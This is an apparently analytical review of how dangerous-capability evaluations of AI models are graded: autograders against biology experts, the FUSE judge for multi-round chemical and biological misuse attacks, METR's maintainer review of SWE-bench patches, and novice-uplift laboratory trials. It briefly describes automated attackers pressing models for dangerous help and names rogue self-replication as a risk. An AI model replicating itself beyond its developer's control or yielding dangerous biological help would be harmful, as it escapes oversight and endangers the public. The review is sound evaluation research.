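Two experts then regrade five randomly chosen plans per task from those the autograder called feasible. One harmless example task was to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. The autograder called 86% of the plans by o1-preview, an OpenAI model, feasible, and 61% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts downgraded more than 70% of the plans they checked. This is a poor result for the autograder, although the percentage comes from only a handful of plans and a downgraded plan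 might still have been feasible.

One common reason for disagreement was that the guide required a plan to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The autograder often accepted a generic vector, while the experts followed the guide's wording and rejected it. Pencharz and colleagues suggest that the team could delete the requirement if the experts think naming the vector is unnecessary, or state in the guide that a generic vector is wrong if they think naming it is essential. Either change should bring the autograder and the experts closer together, but the models will look more capable if the team deletes the requirement than if it enforces it. Better agreement therefore doesn't show that the revised guide is right about which plans would work.

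A more serious weakness is that experts see only plans that the autograder passed, so they can catch scores that are too high but not too low. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that a valid method missing from the guide will get a low score. Having experts check a random sample of the failed plans would help catch such underestimates. Pencharz and colleagues also report that little of the work on one guide carries over to the next task.

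### RAND's comparison of grading methods

RAND, an American research organisation, built a similar autograder for laboratory instructions. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it to assess 11 models, of which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest. They reported that the autograder was on par with human experts, but called this finding preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

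Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, went some way towards providing one. They reused 48 biology answers from the earlier project, each graded by three biologists with doctorates against a list of one to 22 criteria. They added 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. Five language models graded this material using several methods. Their measure of error was the average gap between the autograder's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. With GPT-4.1 as the autograder, the errors were:

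| Method | How it works | Error on replies to harmful requests | Error on biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | One prompt contains the whole marking guide | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| Metaprompting | A language model first rewrites the guide in more detail | 43.6 | 12.9 |
| List of items | The autograder checks each criterion separately and adds up the results | – | 14.4 |
| Criteria decomposition | A language model splits the guide into weighted sub-criteria | 23.5 | – |
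| Prompt optimisation | Software searches for the wording with the least error on synthetic answers | 46.9 | 12.2 |

In the headline result, Dev and colleagues' autograders, using the single rubric, had 9 to 25 percentage points less error than weaker autograders. The comparison was with Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading, on the harmful requests (21 to 25 points), and with the small GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders (9 points). The weaker autograders also used the single rubric, so the gain came mostly from a better grading model rather than from keeping the prompt simple.

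The table is better evidence for simplicity because it keeps the grading model the same. On the harmful requests, the single rubric clearly beat metaprompting and decomposition. Prompt optimisation did very poorly only with GPT-4.1, and its error with the other four models was between 12 and 15 points. On the biology answers, the differences are too small to rank the methods. Weaker autograders seemed to benefit from grading one criterion at a time, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26 points to 16.

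Dev and colleagues also asked three research assistants with at most introductory college biology to grade the 48 answers. Their average error was 18.7 points, against 12.0 for the GPT-4.1 autograder. In the strictest statistical analysis, which accounted for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was not significant. Since the autograder cost less than a thousandth as much, these results make a decent case for using it instead of non-experts. They don't show that it can replace the biologists, because its error was measured against their grades.

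All 48 biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model much weaker than those developers now worry about. Given the warning from Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, the 12-point error may not hold for a leading model's answers. The average error also doesn't show whether the autograder scores too high or too low. An autograder that always adds 12 points has the same average error as one that adds 12 half the time and subtracts 12 the other half, but only the first would shift a model's overall score.

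### A judge that ranks answers well but scores them too high

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of such a shift. It tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and gave each model a *defence* score and a *harm* score from 0 to 100. The defence score measures how well a model resists an automated attacker that keeps pressing for dangerous help over a five-round conversation, so higher is safer. The harm score measures how usable the dangerous content is when a model complies, so higher is worse.

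Three specialists in chemical and biological safety independently graded 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the model's name or the judge's score. Jin and colleagues compared the results using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, and intraclass correlation, which also falls if one grader consistently scores higher than another.

| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
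| Experts with one another, intraclass correlation | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Judge with expert average, intraclass correlation | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Judge with expert average, rank correlation | 0.777 | 0.627 |
| Judge minus experts, average | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Judge minus experts, median where experts say safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Judge minus experts, median where experts say borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Judge minus experts, median where experts say unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

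The judge ranks items in roughly the same order as the experts but scores them much higher. The gap grows with severity on defence and shrinks with severity on harm. A simple explanation for both patterns is that the judge gives fairly high scores to almost everything, so the gap is widest where the experts give low ones. On defence, a low score means the model gave in, so the judge makes the worst failures look much safer than they are. On harm, a low score means the content was harmless, so the judge mostly exaggerates the danger of mild answers.

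Subtracting the average offset wouldn't fix this. Taking 18.4 points off every harm score would leave the typical unsafe answer about 16 points too low, although its original score was nearly right. Taking 23.8 points off every defence score would still leave the typical unsafe conversation scored about 22 points too safe.

This makes the judge unsuitable for a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if the average harm score reaches 50. On the 50 answers that everyone graded, the judge's average was 60.4 and the experts' was 42.0, so the decision would depend on who did the grading. Raising the threshold to compensate would help only if every model produced the same mix of mild and severe answers. Jin and colleagues also converted the models' average harm scores to the experts' scale, using a curve that never reverses the order of two scores. Averages between 69 and 78 became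 averages between 51.5 and 56. But the curve is based on 50 answers from across the 12 models, so it could be quite inaccurate for any one of them. It would be safer to correct a model's average using expert grades for a random sample of its own answers.

Jin and colleagues use the judge, GPT-4o-mini, only to compare models, which seems reasonable for defence. The 12 models' defence scores span 39 points, and the average of five other judge models ranks them almost identically (a correlation of 0.988). Their harm scores span only 8.6 points. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, but answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it. A bias of that size makes the GPT models look more dangerous and could easily change the order.

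Experts graded only about four conversations per model on average, too few to check even the defence ranking directly. The ranking also compares the services customers use, which may include separate filters, rather than the models alone. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns, probably because a filter blocked the reply, and the judge scored each empty reply as a near-perfect defence.

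### How expert disagreement limits agreement

An autograder can't match every expert when the experts differ. Suppose each expert's grade is a shared judgement plus an independent personal error. An autograder that reproduced the shared judgement perfectly would still miss the errors, so its correlation with the experts would be below 1. If two experts' grades correlate at r, the highest correlation we can expect between an autograder and one expert is √r. For the average of k experts, it is

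ceiling = √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

If experts' scores correlate at r = 0.6 with one another, a perfect autograder would correlate at 0.77 with one expert and 0.90 with the average of three. The second figure is higher because averaging cancels some of the experts' personal errors. An autograder can therefore track the experts' consensus more closely than the experts track each other, so the limit Jin and colleagues give, which rules this out, is too strict.

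Applying the formula to their intraclass correlations gives ceilings of about 0.98 for defence and 0.97 for harm. The judge's results, 0.777 and 0.627, are rank correlations, so these ceilings are only a rough guide. But both results are far enough below the ceilings that most of the shortfall must come from the judge.

The experts agreed much less about the part of the harm score that measures how far an answer goes beyond publicly documented information. Two experts' scores averaged 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, while the third's averaged 9.8. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.535 for this part, against 0.817 for the harm score as a whole. This part is also the closest to uplift, which matters most to a safety decision.

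The choice of experts also affects the size of the judge's apparent error. One of the three experts was consistently stricter, with an average defence score of 51, while the others averaged 62 and 63. When Jin and colleagues stretched this expert's harm scores to cover the full scale, the judge's offset fell from 18.4 to 15.4 points. The formula can't detect errors that the experts share. If all three had the same mistaken belief about a technique, they would agree closely, and an autograder could match them perfectly and still be wrong.

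Disagreement between experts can be useful while the marking guide is still changing. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen have several experts grade the same answers because a split can reveal vague guidance or a careless grader. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) add in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that experts sometimes genuinely differ in professional opinion. They refer such cases to a larger group and take a majority vote if necessary. They also use the same statistic to measure how well experts agree with each other and with the autograder, and stop tuning once the autograder reaches the human level or stops improving. This is weak evidence about accuracy in biology because it is a company's account of its own method, tested on news reporting. A majority vote also hides how divided the experts were, so it makes sense to keep their individual grades.

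### Separating the causes of disagreement

A low alpha doesn't show whether an autograder is erratic or just consistently strict. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, separate these possibilities by fitting a regression to the individual grades. In simplified form, it is

tendency towards a high grade = baseline + grader + model + question + answer length

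Each term after the baseline estimates how much that factor raises or lowers grades when the others are held constant. The grader term captures general leniency, and the question term captures difficulty. Estimated cut-points turn the continuous tendency into a grade from 1 to 10, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when expert grades are scarce.

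Extra terms in the regression can test for more specific biases. A term for each combination of grader and model can show whether an autograder favours answers from its own model family, and one for each combination of grader and question can show whether it misreads the guidance for a particular question. When there are several experts and several autograders, the regression can treat the experts as one group and the autograders as another, so that an expert who graded only a few answers doesn't get an extreme estimate by chance.

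In one demonstration, alpha between the human graders and the autograders was below zero, and the regression showed that this was because the humans gave higher grades throughout. After Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency, alpha rose substantially. An autograder like that could still rank answers well, although a negative alpha would normally suggest that it was useless.

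All of their demonstrations use simulated data, so they show that the method can find such patterns in data created for the purpose, but not how common the patterns are in real grading. The demonstrations also use more data than many developers have. The analysis of individual questions uses four questions with 50 answers each, all scored by every grader. Even with simulated data, the test for self-preference was inconclusive because the plausible ranges for the key comparison overlapped.

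If the regression contains only automated grades, a positive length effect could mean that the autograder is biased toward longer laboratory plans or that longer plans are better. To tell which, the developer needs expert grades for the same plans and has to check whether extra length raises the autograder's grades more than the experts'.

The judge in *FUSE* would need a similar comparison. A single leniency term might not explain an offset that ranges from 3.5 to 46 points, so the regression would probably also need a term that lets leniency vary with the answer's severity. Estimating that term would require expert grades for many severe answers, but the judge labelled only eight of the 50 conversations unsafe.

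## Code that passes tests: review by project maintainers

Automated tests can grade code by running it, without human judgement, so software seems easier to evaluate than biology. But the tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and a project's own developers may reject code that passes all of them. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, published a study of how often this happens.

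Coding skill matters for two safety risks. A model that writes good code could speed up AI research, including work on its own successors, beyond what safety measures can keep up with. A model that can run computer systems unaided might also copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, which METR calls rogue replication. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged both risks low and cited the model's *time horizon* of about 2 hours 42 minutes. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they would take a person. If the tests behind this figure pass unusable code, the figure will be too high and the model will seem closer to automating research than it is.

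### How METR ran the review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code as it stood before a real fix, plus a description of the problem, and writes a change to solve it. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, according to the research institute Epoch AI. One set failed before the real fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass.

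METR recruited four active *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, or "merges". Two came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the 500 tasks. METR took the changes from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each change, a maintainer said whether they would merge it or ask for revisions, gave the main reason, and estimated its progress towards a mergeable version, from 0% to 100%. METR didn't tell them who had written which change, only that people had written some of them. It also told them to ignore the usual requirement that a change include its own tests, and it removed leftover debugging files. Both choices favoured the models. The maintainers couldn't use their projects' automatic checks because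 METR had uploaded the changes to old versions of the code. METR instead told them that the changes had passed an automated grader.

Maintainers saw the same task several times, once for each model that had passed the tests, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time. METR checked for this and found no sign of it.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers can reject good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. METR did not adjust the test scores, because the human changes all pass the tests.

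This is a generally useful way to handle noisy experts. A developer that can't establish the right grade for new work can often mix in old work of known quality and see how often the experts recognise its quality.

| Tests compared with maintainers | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, in percentage points | 34.9 (standard error 2.2) | 24.2 (2.7) |
| Yearly growth of the gap, in points | 15.5 (4.6) | 9.6 (5.5) |

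Based on these figures, the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, while the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the changes that passed the tests, or about 42% after adjustment. METR's summary rounds the adjusted figure to "roughly half". LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported a rejection rate of between half and two-thirds depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures.

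The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's standard errors leave out this uncertainty. Including it would raise the standard error of the 24.2-point gap from 2.7 to about 4.3, but the gap would still be far from zero.

A bigger worry is what the division assumes. The share of changes that maintainers accept is

accepted = good share × acceptance rate for good changes + bad share × acceptance rate for bad changes

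Dividing by 68% gives the good share only if maintainers accept good AI changes exactly as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change. METR's study included no changes known to be bad, so it doesn't test the second condition. If maintainers accept 10% of bad changes, the good share of the test-passing AI changes is about 51% rather than 58%. If they accept 20%, it is about 41%. Reviewers do let flawed work through. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it examined, many of which introduced new warnings from a code-checking tool. With little extra work, METR could have measured how often maintainers accept bad changes by including a few deliberately broken ones.

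The other condition could fail in a way that makes the adjusted rate understate the models' performance. The human changes had already passed review once, and METR's maintainers rated them on average as 90% of the way to mergeable, so an AI change that was only just good enough might have less than a 68% chance of acceptance. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since that code was already in their projects. In either case, 68% would be too high a standard for AI work.

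Prejudice against AI-written code would have the same effect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept human-written and AI-written revisions without further explanation, when both had passed automatic checks. For changes that tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers who rejected changes and gave no reason except that the changes looked AI-written. METR hid whether a human or an AI had written the code, but it acknowledges that the code's style could have revealed this.

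METR's other measure depends less on the adjustment. It counts a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, a threshold that about 85% of the human changes met. Without adjustment, the gap on this measure is 23.8 points (standard error 2.0), so maintainers' objections to final details don't fully explain the gap.

### Why maintainers rejected working code

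METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- **Code quality:** the change is wordy, badly styled or ignores the project's conventions.
- **Breaking other code:** the change solves the problem but damages something else.
- **Core functionality:** the change doesn't really solve the problem, or has bugs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality failures among its passing changes. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although many of its failures were now due to poor code quality alone rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

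These reasons for rejection don't all matter equally for safety. A model could still copy itself to another server using code that breaks scikit-learn's naming conventions, so a rejection for quality tells us little about that risk. It is more relevant to AI research, where other people and models have to build on the code, though researchers often put up with messy code in experiments. Core failures matter for both risks because the code doesn't do its job. It would make sense for a risk assessment to report two acceptance rates, one by the maintainers' full standard and one counting only rejections for faults in what the code does.

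Better tests could catch some of the functional faults without maintainers, but they would do little about style problems. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the benchmark's tests and then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 changes that had previously passed (about a fifth), although stricter tests can also reject valid solutions.

### Failed changes, single attempts and three projects

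METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed only 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found one task where the tests had wrongly failed valid work. The UK AI Security Institute's work on laboratory plans had the same limitation, because experts checked only plans that the autograder had passed. METR's results hardly change when it corrects for a rate of one in 27 (3.7%). But even a random sample of 27 would be compatible with a rate of up to about 19%, and this sample wasn't random, since the changes came from a pilot and a later check. At 19%, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 12, so the assumption could account for half of the gap at worst and probably accounts for much less.

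The models also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, so METR doesn't claim to have compared AI with people on equal terms. It claims that people who take a benchmark score at face value may overestimate how useful a model is without more elicitation or human feedback, but not that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It also doesn't claim that the models are incapable of passing review, since better prompting might fix many of the faults. For risk assessment, the maintainers' acceptance rate is therefore closer to a lower bound on capability than to an estimate of it.

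Data from ordinary use shows how much difference revision might make. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou studied 25,264 AI-written changes submitted to public projects between May and July 2025. The projects merged about 80% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). In most cases a single developer read the code, fixed any problems and merged it. This is consistent with METR's results, because these developers could choose the AI's tasks, repair its work and set their own standard for merging. Merge decisions also depend on more than quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes and found that some stayed unmerged because of workflow and timing, as well as failed tests and incomplete solutions.

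Repairing AI code takes time, though. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced AI agents, the share of changes that reviewers sent back for revision nearly doubled, and the average time from submission to merging rose by 49%. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. It now says that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes that finding slightly less surprising.

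It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond these three projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the large gap for pytest could reflect the project or one strict reviewer. METR's error bars account for variation among the changes but not among reviewers, and four different reviewers might well produce an average several points higher or lower.

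The tasks were also small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while those in its earlier study, *METR Research Update*, averaged more than 500. That study covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. It too found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor quality. It was published with a caveat that the numbers were too small to take very seriously. Research engineering looks more like the 500-line tasks, so the March study is probably better evidence of whether a gap exists than of its size in the work that matters most for risk.

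### Whether the gap changes with newer models

To convert test scores into maintainers' judgements, a developer needs to know whether the relation between them stays the same from one model to the next. METR estimates that the adjusted gap grew by 9.6 points a year, but it calls the evidence weak, which seems right. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and it fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that led the field at their release, which leaves out GPT-5. The gap grew in Sphinx and pytest but seemed to shrink in scikit-learn.

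The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance can grow even if passing the tests means as much as it did before. If maintainers always accepted 58% of test-passing changes after adjustment, the gap would widen by 42% of any rise in test scores. The models' scores rose by about 28 points a year, so the gap would widen by about 12 points a year. METR's figure of 9.6 points is slightly lower. On these data, it is more natural to extrapolate the share of passing changes that maintainers accept than the gap in points.

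Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post replying to METR, argues that acceptance rates haven't improved since early 2025. Its author predicted each of five models' rates from the other four and compared the squared errors. A flat line did best, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step upwards and 0.0129 for a rising line. This means the flat line missed by about 10 points and the rising line by about 11, which is far too small a difference to choose between them with only five models. METR's line rises by about 18 points a year, or 11 points in the seven months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 95 tasks per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is about nine points, so the study could easily miss an improvement of that size.

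METR also converted the results into time horizons:

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

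The tests overstate the horizon by a factor of two for the oldest model and about 20 for GPT-5. METR warns that most of these figures are extrapolations because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. It is confident only that tests overstate horizons by a lot. The table is therefore unsuitable for converting a new model's horizon.

METR estimates that tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports study co-author Joel Becker's comment that even a tenfold gap closes quickly if capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap would close in about eight to 17 months. This assumes that horizons judged by maintainers grow as fast as those judged by tests, which the study was too small to establish. If he is right, a test score that overstates what a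 model can do now may accurately describe models a year later, so the gap should give developers planning safeguards little reassurance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar blind review of newer models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers turned their standards for merging into criteria that tests, scripts and a language model can check. A change that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

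Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. So a much newer model still often fell short of what maintainers asked for. We can't tell from these scores whether the gap has narrowed, because the tasks are different and harder, and the score isn't an acceptance rate.

FrontierCode is also a proxy score. Lu and colleagues say it makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but this is the developer's own analysis, and they don't report having maintainers review the models' changes blind. One of their examples shows how strict a blocker can be. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function, but Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the change failed because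 it could cause trouble if someone later altered the function. A maintainer might reasonably reject the change for that reason, or might merge it and fix the problem in a minute.

The benchmark has changed since June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the model looked up a solution online, and Cognition's public leaderboard has moved on to version 2.0. The settings behind METR's numbers are also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, in February 2026 Epoch significantly upgraded the software it uses to run models, and METR used runs from before that upgrade.

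The best way to find out whether the gap has changed would be to give maintainers a mixed batch of changes from old and new models, again without saying which is which. Including some changes that METR's maintainers graded the first time would also reveal any shift in their standards. METR expects that standards may shift as AI systems write and review more code, and this may already be happening. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, in which three in four maintainers said they use AI tools to help vet submissions. If maintainers did so in a repeat of METR's study, their verdicts would no longer be fully independent of the models they were judging.

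## Biology benchmarks against randomized laboratory trials

A maintainer can judge a model's code directly because the code is the finished product, but in biology the model supplies only advice, and safety depends on what a person can do with it in the laboratory. By early 2025, the benchmark evidence looked worrying. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers diagnosing and rescuing failed experiments, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists, even though the virologists answered questions from their own specialties. Luca Righetti, who helped run a laboratory trial to find out what such scores mean for novices, writes in a post for METR that this result left open how much a model would help them in practice.

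The 94% figure is the model's rank against experts, not its accuracy. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except language models and colleagues. They scored about 22% (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A model can therefore beat nearly every virologist and still get most of the questions wrong. Experts using the model can catch some of its mistakes, but novices mostly can't.

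### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It is the same study by Hong and colleagues in which only nine of 153 novices completed the core workflow. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' misuse filters switched off.

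Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks: a warm-up in pipetting, three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a measurement task. Together, the core tasks imitate the steps from a genetic sequence to a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

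The researchers registered the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the participants started, and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know the group assignments. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

The success rates for the individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its own summary of the trial:

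| Task | Internet only | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest (p = 0.059), and model users also reached the goal about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant (80% against 63%), but this was one of several comparisons, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

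Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17. Both figures are less impressive than they sound because the steps aren't independent. Participants have to complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a few extra people getting started in the model group can produce a lead at every later step.

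Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimate that, for a typical task of this kind, access to the models multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, although the researchers chose the method after seeing that the planned one would yield little information.

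### What nine completions can rule out

Most experts had expected a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The table compares the trial's result with the forecast that Hong and colleagues report and the rates they assumed when they planned the trial.

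| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet plus models | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | +21.6 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 | +15.0 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| 95% interval for the observed result | 3% to 14% | 2% to 13% | 0.24 to 2.62 | −10 to +7 |

The forecast for the internet group falls within the margin of error, but the one for the model group is far too high. The result also rules out a gain of 15 percentage points under the trial's conditions, though the models may still double the success rate, which is roughly the ratio the forecasters predicted.

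The difference between percentage points and ratios matters for risk. If only 6.6% of novices can finish in eight weeks, doubling that share adds fairly few capable people. But a determined attacker might have much longer. If half of people with that much time could finish without a model, the same kind of help might add many more.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require around 310 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

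The result also depended heavily on a few able people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had finished the core sequence. Based on the percentages, about nine people in the internet group succeeded at virus production, and five of them also succeeded at cloning. In the model group, about 14 succeeded at virus production, but only four of them also succeeded at cloning. If success at the two tasks were independent, we would expect about two finishers in each group. Some novices were evidently good at all three tasks, and the headline comparison could have reversed if one or two of them had been in the other group.

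The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models and weak evidence about anything smaller, so its p-value doesn't show that the models made no difference. Righetti says several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the trial, which seems about right.

### Studies at a computer, on paper and in a smaller laboratory

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran the most useful comparison, reported by Zhang and colleagues. It also gave novices access to mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4, but participants worked on computers rather than in a laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between having the models and having only the internet. Another 47 people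 with scientific training and programming experience typically did one longer task each, with or without the models.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a factor of about three and a half. The headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, slightly better than the experts.

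The models usually did even better on their own than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49%, while novices who used them scored 25%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, was an exception, with novices who used models scoring 28% and the best model alone scoring 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended tasks. But a few participants had found questions from this exam posted in full online, so the exam result is weak evidence.

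The only task set on which the models didn't help novices was a long exercise in virology design, where novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Everyone had received the scientific paper that the exercise was based on. If that is why the models didn't help, part of their advantage on other tasks comes from finding information, and it shrinks when people already have that information. This is hard to confirm because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

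The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts who used models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds that much higher would raise a 20% success rate to 54%. The institute has checked selected plans in a laboratory. This is better evidence than a quiz, but it only addresses whether a plan could work and doesn't show whether the person who wrote it could carry it out.

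Using a model doesn't always produce large gains in written planning. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* collects earlier studies and expresses each result as a ratio of performance with a model to performance without one. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found a ratio of 1.15, which wasn't statistically significant. Anthropic's trials on plans for acquiring biological weapons found ratios of 2.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.5 with Claude Opus 4. The models, participants and scoring all differed, so these figures don't show a trend.

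Laboratory evidence apart from the Active Site trial is limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without completed the three-day procedure on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without had completed it.

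The researchers had also said they would count the procedure as successful only if a final test detected the intended product. One participant in each group finished the procedure but failed that test, so the totals under this criterion are three and two. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more similar. The pilot is consistent with anything from no uplift to a large uplift.

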